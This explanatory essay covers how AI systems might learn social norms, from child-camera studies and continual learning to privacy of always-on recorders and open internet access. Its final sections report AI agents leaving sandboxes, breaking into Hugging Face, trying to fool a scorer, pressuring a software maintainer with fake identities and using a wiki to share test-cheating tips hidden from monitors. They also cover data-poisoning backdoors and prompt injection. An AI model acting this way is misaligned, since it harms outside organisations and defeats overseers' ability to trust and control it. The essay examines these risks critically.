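In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on something close to a child's own experience, using 60 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head. The study covered word learning rather than social norms. They used contrastive learning, which turns each video frame and the words spoken at that moment into lists of numbers. Training makes the lists more similar when the frame and the words occurred together and less similar when they did not. People might say "ball" in the kitchen, in the garden and on the stairs, but a ball is in view at those moments more often than chance would predict, so the model gradually associates the word with balls.

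The model learned to match words to pictures, including photographs of objects from outside the child's home. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to three children, with about seven times as much data thanks to automatic transcription.

Frank and colleagues used much more footage, 2,441 hours from 48 children. They tested whether their models could match a word to one of four photographs, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model scored 81.6%, but its vision came from a network already trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. When the researchers trained the vision part on the children's videos instead, the models still beat chance but did far worse. Models with pretrained vision could learn the names of things from the home footage, but the footage was a poor source for training vision itself.

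Most speech in the recordings was also of little use. In an automatic check, only 10% of the frames came with words that referred to something visible, although comparison with human ratings suggests the true figure is about 16%. A model trained only on the frames that passed the check scored 88.8%, higher than one trained on all the frames. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes caregivers' speech in such footage as sparse and poorly synchronised with the picture. For manners, the useful share could be smaller still, since people often comment on a lapse long after it happened, or avoid mentioning it.

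The models improved steadily from the start, unlike children. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than the models received but know few of the test words. They then learn very fast. Frank and colleagues suggest that growing memory, attention and social understanding may explain this acceleration. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never came up in its training.

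These studies mostly concern concrete nouns, and the families were fairly similar, many with high incomes. They provide little direct evidence about norms. But naming a cup is far easier than learning when to offer one, so if a model needed internet data as well as daily footage even to name cups, a camera alone is unlikely to be enough for learning manners. It looks more useful for teaching a broadly trained model the habits of a particular home.

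### Why new lessons can overwrite old ones

A child can take in corrections for years without forgetting how to speak. Neural networks are prone to losing what they learned earlier when they are trained on something new, because different lessons share the same weights. Researchers described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989.

A tiny network shows how it happens. Suppose that it rates how welcome a joke is, from −1 to 1, by adding a weight shared by all places to a weight for the particular place:

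rating at home = shared + home

rating at the office = shared + office

All three weights start at 0. The network first learns that a joke is welcome at home, with a target of 1. Standard training changes both weights in the sum equally, so each becomes 0.5. Next, the network learns that the joke is unwelcome at the office, with a target of −1. The office rating is already 0.5 because it includes the shared weight, so training lowers the shared weight and the office weight by 0.75 each. This corrects the office rating, but it also lowers the shared weight to −0.25 and the home rating from 1 to 0.25, even though the joke is still welcome at home.

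The network could have learned both lessons, because weights of 0 for shared, 1 for home and −1 for the office satisfy both. Training that alternated between the two examples would have found a solution, so the order of the lessons caused the damage.

This is why one of the three groups of remedies IBM describes replays old examples among the new ones. In a home, that could mean keeping recordings of the family. A second group limits changes to the weights that matter for what the model learned earlier, as in DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation from 2017. The third adds capacity for new skills.

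Large models also forget less than small ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that language models already go through several very different stages of training, which could not work if each stage wiped out the last. Pretraining reduces forgetting, especially in larger models, partly because different lessons then interfere less with one another. Transformer argued that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as in the tiny ones of 35 years ago. The success of post-training suggests that this is too strong, at least for a few large, carefully mixed stages, but a stream of small lessons from one household is a harder case.

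### How far continual learning has come by late 2026

Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, who co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Others were still unconvinced late in the year. The podcaster Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models are still less productive at work because they lack some learning abilities, even though GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics.

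Systems that keep their weights frozen and learn through notes and context make some progress with experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated learning from existing ability by running each system with and without memory of earlier tasks:

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes instead, and purpose-built memory systems generally did worse than plain context. A common failure was sticking to an early, wrong belief despite feedback. An assistant with this fault might decide in its first week that a family likes music at breakfast and keep playing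 it after they complain.

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested AI agents on 120 series of five work assignments, in which an agent had to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. These results include one chance to revise after feedback on a failed attempt, which raised the typical system's pass rate by only 5.3 percentage points. The low pass rates do not measure learning alone, because one difficult assignment blocks all those after it. Newer models may do better.

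Changing the weights remains harder. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten discussed making repeated small updates to a model for one company or task. As reported in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* by 张, he said that models start to lose general abilities after hundreds of updates based on examples. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

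*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, proposes a way round this trade-off by dividing a model's operation into waking and sleeping phases. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term components. While asleep, it takes no input and transfers the information to long-term weights, then trains on examples that it generates itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains that the model stores new facts in fresh weights instead of overwriting old ones. In one test, the model learned a series of unfamiliar languages with almost no loss of the earlier ones. This is real progress on forgetting, but a week of family life lacks the clear right answers that languages have.

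A model can edit its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8% this way. In five of eight sessions it withdrew its edit, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers want a person to approve every model that changes itself.

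For a household assistant, written notes are therefore easier to correct as well as easier to build. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the family likes music at breakfast, someone can find the note and delete it. The same mistake in the model's weights would be much harder to find, and correcting it could disturb something else the assistant had learned.

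## Always-on cameras and microphones

To learn that a family likes quiet at dinner, a household assistant has to listen during dinner. A device that recorded for 16 hours a day would collect 5,840 hours in a year, more than twice the head-camera footage from 48 children that Frank and colleagues used. If its owner met 20 people a day, it would also record 7,300 encounters a year with bystanders who may never have agreed to be recorded. Many of these encounters would involve the same neighbours, colleagues and children's friends, so the device could build a detailed record of people who don't own one.

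Current devices mostly record for only part of the day, but they are already common. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica sold about 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, according to Khaama Press' *Smart Glasses Boom Raises Global Privacy Fears Over Secret Recording*. If one in a hundred of those pairs recorded all day, together they would capture about 511 million encounters a year.

### From the sensor to the company's servers

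An always-on device records everyone within range, but usually only its owner can switch it off, and even owners forget that it is recording. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* (2026) relays a contractor's account of a wearer who put the glasses down on a bedside table. The wearer's wife then came in and undressed, presumably unaware that the glasses were recording.

An always-on device may process sound locally to select what to send. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Echo speaker checks for the acoustic pattern of a wake word such as "Alexa", and by default it stores and sends nothing until it detects one. False detections can cause accidental recordings. Under Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the company stores these too, and deletes them within 90 days of detecting the mistake. If its systems never detect the mistake,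 Meta can keep the recording for up to a year, like any other. Meta's recordings include background sound, so a recording of a wearer's question may also contain part of someone else's conversation.

Uploading a recording exposes it to the company's staff and contractors, and to anyone who breaks into the servers. TechCabal describes tests in which many AI features of Meta's glasses needed a cloud connection. Owners of some Echo speakers could once keep their voice commands on the device, but WashU's *How Alexa is listening* reports that Amazon removed this option and wants to use the commands to train its newer assistant, Alexa+.

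OpenAI may soon face the same choice. According to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026), the company is developing a speaker with a camera and facial recognition that would observe its users and suggest actions, such as an early night before a morning meeting. The Business Times' *From smart glasses to AI pins* reports on what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told journalists in December 2025. He said that most people would not want a device that watches their whole life to run on a cloud server, but that local processing might take a couple of years longer. The speaker could go on sale as early as February 2027, so the first version may still have to send some of what its camera captures to a cloud server.

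### The people who review the footage

Companies often pay people to label recordings before training a model on them. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published interviews with workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, who labelled footage from Meta's glasses. The workers described footage of people using the toilet, undressing and having sex, and of bank cards. One worker said of the people recording, "I don’t think they know, because if they knew, they wouldn’t be recording."

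The reviewers told the newspapers that they had to keep working however disturbing the material was, and that anyone who asked questions could lose their job. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* adds that they worked in offices full of cameras, where the company banned personal phones.

Meta replied that it filters the data to protect people's privacy, for example by blurring faces. A former employee told the newspapers that the software sometimes misses faces, especially in difficult light. Even a low failure rate would matter at this scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each encounter lasts ten frames and that the software misses a face in 1% of frames at random. The probability that at least one frame shows the face is:

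1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

In a year with 7,300 encounters, reviewers would see a recognisable face in about 700. In practice, failures to hide a face would cluster in badly lit places, so the same failure rate would expose fewer people, but those places include bedrooms at night.

Meta later ended its contract with Sama, saying the firm did not meet its standards, which Sama disputed. The decision affected more than 1,000 workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors*.

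The footage has also led to a lawsuit in a US federal court in California. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, reports that the plaintiffs expanded it in August to include people who had never worn the glasses. They argue that even a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to a recording has not agreed to let the company store it and show it to reviewers overseas. Meta rejects the allegations, and the plaintiffs have not proved them in court. Still, consent at the moment of capture is a real problem, because both people in the conversation may be unaware that the company will store and review the recording.

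### What the makers keep and train on

The longer a company keeps recordings, the more chances people have to misuse them. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* describes two US cases against Amazon from 2023. The company had to pay $25 million for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and $5.8 million in refunds after employees and contractors had access to footage from its Ring home cameras.

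Makers differ in what they keep and whether they train models on it:

| Device | What the maker keeps | Does it train models? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's glasses: voice | Recordings and transcripts, by default for up to a year | Yes |
| Meta's glasses: photos and videos | Only what the wearer shares with Meta's services | Possibly, if shared with Meta AI |
| Amazon's Bee | Encrypted transcripts and summaries, but no audio | Probably not, unless the customer shares them |
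| OpenAI's reported speaker | Unknown | Unknown |

The rules for Meta's glasses depend on the feature and the country. Meta says in a question-and-answer sheet for shop staff that it does not train AI on pictures in the wearer's own gallery. Pictures shared with Meta AI fall under that product's policy instead. According to the same sheet, Meta has used interactions with Meta AI in the European Union (EU) to improve its AI since 27 May 2026. Owners in the EU, but not in the United States, can refuse to have their voice recordings stored, as Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* explains.

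Bee, a wearable recorder that Amazon bought in 2025, transcribes conversations and discards the sound. Amazon promises that nobody else, including its own staff, can open a customer's transcripts unless the customer shares them. If that is true, Amazon cannot train AI on unshared transcripts. But Bee's privacy page links to Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026), which allows the company to use customers' information to develop generative AI. It is therefore unclear which policy applies to transcripts that a customer shares.

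### Why a model may repeat what it heard

Training can also expose people through the model itself. A model may memorise part of a recording and later reproduce it for someone else.

The pretraining penalty helps explain why. Suppose a mother tells a babysitter the four-digit code for the front door. From general patterns in how families talk, a model can predict that a code comes next, but not which one. If it gives all 10,000 codes equal probability, its penalty is about 9.2. If it has stored this code and gives it a probability of 0.95, the penalty falls to about 0.05. Training therefore rewards the model for memorising a detail that the family would not want it to repeat.

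Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that a language model can reproduce private details from its training data. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate large amounts of text, and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised. Of these, 604 were copies of training data, and some contained people's names, telephone numbers and addresses. Some of the private details had appeared in only one document. Researchers later recovered photographs of individual people from image generators.

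Repetition makes memorisation much more likely. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models generated it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by removing duplicates, and Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* lists this among the company's possible measures. Removing duplicates would be harder with recordings of a home, because a father may give the same telephone number in fifty conversations and no two recordings would be identical.

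These experiments show that models can memorise web text and captioned pictures, but not how often a model trained on household recordings would reveal something from them. Developers now block some private details in models' answers. Because models can memorise training data, unwanted recordings have to be deleted before training. Removing a recording's effect on the weights is much harder than deleting the file.

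### How people behave around a recorder

An always-on camera could give a fairer sample of daily life than television does if people behaved as they would without it, but there is good evidence that they often don't.

Srigley and colleagues (2014) measured how being watched affects hand cleaning in a hospital where electronic dispensers counted how often staff cleaned their hands. Staff used the corridor dispensers about three times as often when a human auditor was in view as when none was. A model trained only on the hours when an auditor was in view would greatly overestimate how often hospital staff clean their hands.

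The recordings would still be useful. The staff did more of what they knew others approved of, so people who know they are being watched may show what others approve of (the injunctive norm) more clearly than what people usually do (the descriptive norm). An AI would be wrong to treat this behaviour as typical.

A familiar camera on a kitchen shelf probably affects people's behaviour less than an auditor with a clipboard does, and after a month it may have almost no effect. Once people forget the camera, the developer gets more natural footage, but their consent is weaker because they are no longer deciding whether to let it record them.

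Owners also choose when to record. In *AI devices that see, listen and record*, Eadicicco describes months of wearing Bee, Meta's glasses and another recorder for CNN. Asking permission felt natural at networking events but odd at a game night with friends, and Eadicicco often left the devices in a bag or a drawer. If other owners do the same, recordings made with permission will contain too many professional conversations and too few relaxed ones.

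Microphones also pick up fiction. ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon acquires a wearable company whose product is always listening* mentions reports that Bee had mistaken background media for real speech. If a family watches a crime drama every evening, the characters' arguments could be recorded as the family's own, and the distortions of television would enter the one source that was supposed to correct them.

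### Laws on recording and biometric data

American federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if at least one participant consents, so a person wearing a microphone can supply that consent by joining in. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent for private conversations. A microphone left on in a kitchen is a harder case, because it may record two guests talking while the owner is out of the room, when neither guest has consented.

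LG's new televisions can record in the background, and the company asks owners to notify anyone who enters their home to comply with wiretapping laws, according to TechRadar's *The great privacy revolt*. This leaves owners to explain a recording system they did not design. Meta likewise makes wearers responsible for getting consent.

Filming in public without sound is usually legal in the United States, but biometric laws can apply when software measures a face or a voice. The best known, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, and it allows people to sue. Complying is difficult for a home device that uses facial recognition, because it may have to measure every visitor's face to identify its owner.

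In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any recording from which someone could identify a person. It exempts purely personal or household activity, but not a company that trains a model on the recordings. The company needs a legal basis, has to inform the people recorded and may collect no more than its purpose requires. The legal basis can be consent, but companies sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. Biometric data used to identify someone is subject to stricter rules and usually requires explicit consent.

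Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy organisation NOYB, told the Swedish newspapers that training AI on footage from the glasses should require explicit consent too. The EU has not recognised Kenyan data protection as adequate, so a company needs other legal safeguards to send the footage there. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not necessarily anonymous, so data protection law may still apply after training.

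### Inferring emotions from recordings

While testing Bee, Eadicicco mentioned during a board game that she would be moving to a new apartment in the autumn. The app later reminded her to book movers, which she found useful. It also interpreted her words as anxiety about "stability" and her "sense of home", although she had not felt anxious about the move, and suggested that she photograph a favourite corner of her current apartment.

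Amazon replied that such insights can be less precise early on, when Bee has little context, and that users can mark them as inaccurate. Eadicicco could do this because she knew what she felt and could see the mistake. If the app had drawn the same conclusion about a friend at the table, the friend would probably never have known.

Such a mistake could do more damage at work, where a manager might take it for a fact about an employee. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Employers cannot use cameras to judge whether staff are enthusiastic in meetings, and schools cannot use them to detect bored pupils. The ban does not cover systems that detect a driver's fatigue, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

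The ban does not cover private homes, although people there still have a right to know when an emotion recognition system is operating. It also applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a tone of voice. Bee apparently drew its conclusion from the words in a transcript, so the ban might not apply even if an employer did the same with a recorded meeting, though the GDPR still would.

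The Act also largely exempts research and development before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer who trained an emotion model on actors in a laboratory might therefore be exempt, while one who tested it on employees in an office probably would not be.

### Benefits and safeguards

Live cameras can be very useful, especially to blind people. Meta's glasses work with Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind and partially sighted people with volunteers and AI through live video. Meta says more than 900,000 blind and partially sighted people use the app. Travellers can get a sign translated without taking out a phone. TechRadar's interviewer suggests that a woman might want to film a potential attacker. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, told CNN that the more an assistant knows about people's day, the more it can do for them.

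Most of these benefits come from using a picture or conversation at the time. For example, a model can read the number on an approaching bus for a blind man, then discard the picture without training on it. Training on recordings needs a different justification. Meta argues, for example, that storing recordings of regional dialects helps its products understand the people who speak them. That is a good reason to collect such speech, but Meta could collect it from volunteers.

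Processing on the device protects people from the company and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but not from the device's owner. A controlling husband could use a perfectly secure recorder to find out what his wife said to her sister. Lauren Hendry Parsons, a director at the Mozilla Foundation, told TechRadar that the risks of ambient recording fall most heavily on people who already have less control, including survivors of domestic abuse.

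Bee offers a partial alternative to local processing. *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence* (Korshakov, 2026), written by a Bee engineer, describes encryption keys managed on the customer's device and public logs that outsiders can use to check which software handles the data. These measures make Amazon's promise easier to verify, but they don't help bystanders who never saw it.

Recording lights help only if people notice and understand them. Meta's light has no off switch, and the camera stops working if somebody covers the light. But Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* (2026) cites reports that some wearers pay third parties to disable it. Eadicicco points out that few people look at a wristband during a conversation. A guest who sees a light may still not feel able to object to being recorded, and Parsons argues that notifying people is not the same as getting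 their consent.

Bee discards the sound after transcribing it, which protects the speaker but also removes the pauses and tone of voice that a system meant to learn from people could use. A developer who wants those has to keep the recording for longer, and so needs a better form of permission than a light on a wristband.

Research recordings are an alternative to footage from always-on devices. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,670 hours of first-person video from 931 volunteers in nine countries, and the researchers blurred faces where necessary. A single always-on device would record more than that in a year, but the *Ego4D* videos cover far more households and come from people who agreed to take part.

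Researchers can also record less. For *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (2007), Mehl, Vazire and colleagues gave 396 students a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes, and estimated that women and men each spoke about 16,000 words a day. On this schedule, a year of 16-hour days would produce about 234 hours of sound instead of 5,840. Participants in studies that use this recorder can usually listen to the clips and delete any they want before a researcher hears them.

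Paying for a few hundred hours of recordings from each of many different homes would probably teach a model more about social norms than recording everything in one. Volunteers are not a perfect sample, but developers can measure and partly correct for who volunteers. Some volunteers will also behave better than usual because they know about the recorder, and their friends need a chance to refuse to be recorded.

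## Open internet access during development

People who write web pages sometimes try to change what a system learns, which a family in front of a camera rarely does. Internet access may also let the system post messages, open accounts and run software on other people's machines, while a camera only gives it input.

### Three grades of access

The lowest level of access is training on a stored crawl, a copy of web pages that a program collected on known dates. Developers can filter this fixed collection before training and, if the model later behaves oddly, search it for the cause. Filtering will still miss some harmful pages, and the copy goes out of date.

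At the middle grade, the model reads live pages. This gives it current news, but the owner of a page can change it shortly before the model reads it, or show the model a version that people never see. Reading also sends out a little information, because a website receives the address of every page the model requests from it.

The highest grade of access lets the model post, log in or run software elsewhere, so its mistakes can affect people who don't know it exists.

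The kind of internet access a model has doesn't determine whether its weights change. A model whose weights are frozen can still post insults, and developers could restrict a continual learner to a stored crawl. The riskiest combination is a continual learner that can also post, because strangers could change its weights and it could then act on what they taught it.

Learning social norms requires reading but not posting. The models that predicted Americans' ratings so accurately had learned mostly from stored text, and live pages would add whatever has changed since that text was collected. Posting would let people correct the system, and correction helps children learn manners. For example, the system could ask a forum whether to bring wine to a dinner and learn from the replies. But the people on the forum have not agreed to teach it, and some will be joking. Paid testers or the family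 that uses the system can correct it instead, without giving it an account anywhere.

### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that could post on Twitter and learned from strangers. Microsoft aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24 and told them it would get smarter the more they chatted with it. Within hours, some users were working together to feed it racist and sexist material. Tay was soon praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

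Many of the worst posts came from a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to, which involves no learning. But when somebody asked whether a British comedian was an atheist, Tay answered that the comedian had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, though nobody had told it to repeat this. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

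Tay shows how easily a small group can dominate the input to a system that learns from users while it is running. If 200 people send it 100 messages each while 10,000 others send one each, the 200 supply two-thirds of the messages. Nobody at Microsoft checked what Tay had learned before it posted again, whereas Cursor tests each new version of its coding model before release.

Tay is weaker evidence about present systems than people often assume. With a frozen model, bad behaviour that a user provokes normally ends with the conversation, unless the system stores it in a note. Tay is also poor evidence about how ordinary web text affects a model, because its users attacked it on purpose.

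### Data poisoning

Unlike the public attack on Tay, data poisoning can stay hidden. An attacker plants documents where a developer will collect them, and the model trained on them behaves normally until a certain phrase appears. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced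 gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it.

Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, but attacks with 100 did not work reliably. The largest model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with about 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack worked about as well on both. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

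A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appeared only in the 250 poisoned documents. The billions of clean pages didn't contain it, so they didn't counteract what the model learned about the phrase. But to change a model's general opinions, the new documents have to outweigh everything else in its training data on the subject. Waight and colleagues used thousands of scripted articles to shift a model's answers about the Chinese government.

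The study is limited because it tested gibberish, which is easy to notice and does little harm. It also did not establish whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or for subtler behaviour, such as treating complaints as rude whenever a certain company's name comes up. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, though that may not be very hard. Carlini and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that for about $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images. The collection was a list of web addresses, some of which had come up for sale since it was compiled. Storing the images themselves would have prevented this.

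An AI that keeps learning from the internet would be especially vulnerable to planted examples, because one busy forum could contain 164 of them, the number that overrode a model's charter.

### Prompt injection

A web page can also affect a model without changing its weights. In a prompt injection, a page contains instructions written for the model to follow. A recipe page might include a line in white text on a white background telling the assistant to send the family's calendar to a stranger. The model receives its user's request and the page as one sequence of tokens, so it has to infer from the content which parts to obey.

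Models have become much better at this, but an attacker can keep trying. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test by the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded about 5% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded in about 34% of cases, and with a hundred, in 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred would be:

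1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The actual figure is lower, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks no matter how often the attacker varied them, and was vulnerable to others. In a separate browsing test with added safeguards, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% and said this was still a meaningful risk. Those results are a year old, and attackers and models have changed since.

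The damage depends on what the system can do. An injection on the recipe page could make a read-only system give a wrong answer, but it could not make the system send the calendar anywhere unless the attacker also found a way to hide the calendar in a page request. If the system keeps notes, an injected sentence such as "this family enjoys being interrupted" could also remain in its memory long after the page is gone.

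### Tests that a model has read about

Developers rely on tests to find out whether training has gone wrong, and open access makes those tests less informative. Suppose a model has seen the answers to a share k of the questions in a test, and can answer a share s of the others. Its score is:

score = k + (1 − k) × s

A model that can answer 60% of the questions unaided would score 72% after seeing the answers to 30% of them. With live internet access, the share of answers it has seen can increase during the test. In the training runs that OpenAI reviewed in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, most of the cheating consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files.

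If researchers publish a survey of norms, a model can look up what Americans think of belching on a bus. This is fine for a user who wants to know, but a researcher who mistakes the answer for a prediction would overestimate how well the model handles situations that no survey has covered.

Tests of conduct are even harder to protect, because a description of the scenario may be enough to spoil them. Newspapers have described the test in which an email assistant can blackmail an executive, and a model that has read those articles may behave well because it recognises the story. Reading about a test may also make a model behave worse. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes brought up details from the fictional scenarios of an earlier experiment on deception, apparently because transcripts of the experiment had entered its training data. Researchers can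 mark such transcripts with a unique code so that developers can filter them out, but this doesn't filter out newspaper retellings.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence about what a system might do to the internet comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The company had also switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full ability.

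Some agents got onto the internet anyway, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to a summary by one of the three investigators (Greenblatt, 2026).

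The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private collections of code. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected with such benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it revoked the affected credentials, brought in outside specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

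### What the agents were after

OpenAI concluded that the agents carried out the attack to get the solutions to their tasks. METR gave a different explanation. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. METR found that most of their effort, including the attack, went into learning how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. If so, hundreds of agents broke into a real company largely because of a wrong inference from the paper.

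METR's account fits the evidence better, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. OpenAI's account is partly right, because some agents still looked for solutions to particular tasks.

Impossible tasks played a large part. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the benchmark, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

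(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Earlier training had also reinforced unwanted behaviour in the research model. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased during a training run. It also found that the model had trained when agents already had a message board and internet access that nobody had intended to give them. A system's access during development can therefore affect what it learns to do, as well as what it does at the time.

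The agents joined the attack despite recognising, according to METR, that it was outside their assigned task. This is a more serious version of the failure in which models looked for a ball in somebody's bedroom. The agents could also read that hundreds of others were already taking part. This may have influenced them the way a littered car park influences a driver, but that is a guess. OpenAI does list messages from other agents among the causes.

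OpenAI points out that its products have protections that were missing from the test. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about the proposal to give a system open access during development, when such protections are often missing.

METR acknowledges that its investigation had limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope, and there was so much material that they relied on AI agents to read much of it, though the agents were often unreliable. They did not examine how well OpenAI responded. A monitoring tool had detected suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

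### Access by mistake and access by design

The break-in led other developers to check their own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but this was false because of a misunderstanding with a contractor.

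One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, considered whether to publish a harmful software package. It correctly reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but wrongly persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Three incidents are too few to show a trend.

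AISI gave its models internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The agent had learned about people only from text, but it could evidently use social pressure, a skill that the proposal would improve.

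| Tests run by | Internet access | Extent | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not intended | About 700 agents in the attack | Parts of Hugging Face breached |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | 6 of 141,006 runs | Three organisations breached |
| AISI | Granted on purpose | 10 of 122 runs | No real-world harm found |

These figures can't show which arrangement is safest, because the tasks, models and counting methods all differed. All three organisations were also testing hacking with safeguards off, whereas a system reading etiquette guides has much less reason to attack anyone.

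Agents have also misused the internet in less dramatic ways. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming over about two months. They used it to exchange advice on cheating in their tests and hiding this from human monitors. When moderators began to delete the pages, one agent told the others where to find a backup. Independent researchers later identified at least 12 more sites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without authorisation, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. If a crawl copied those wiki pages, the next model trained on it would be exposed to their advice, even if that model never went online.

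### California and the European Commission

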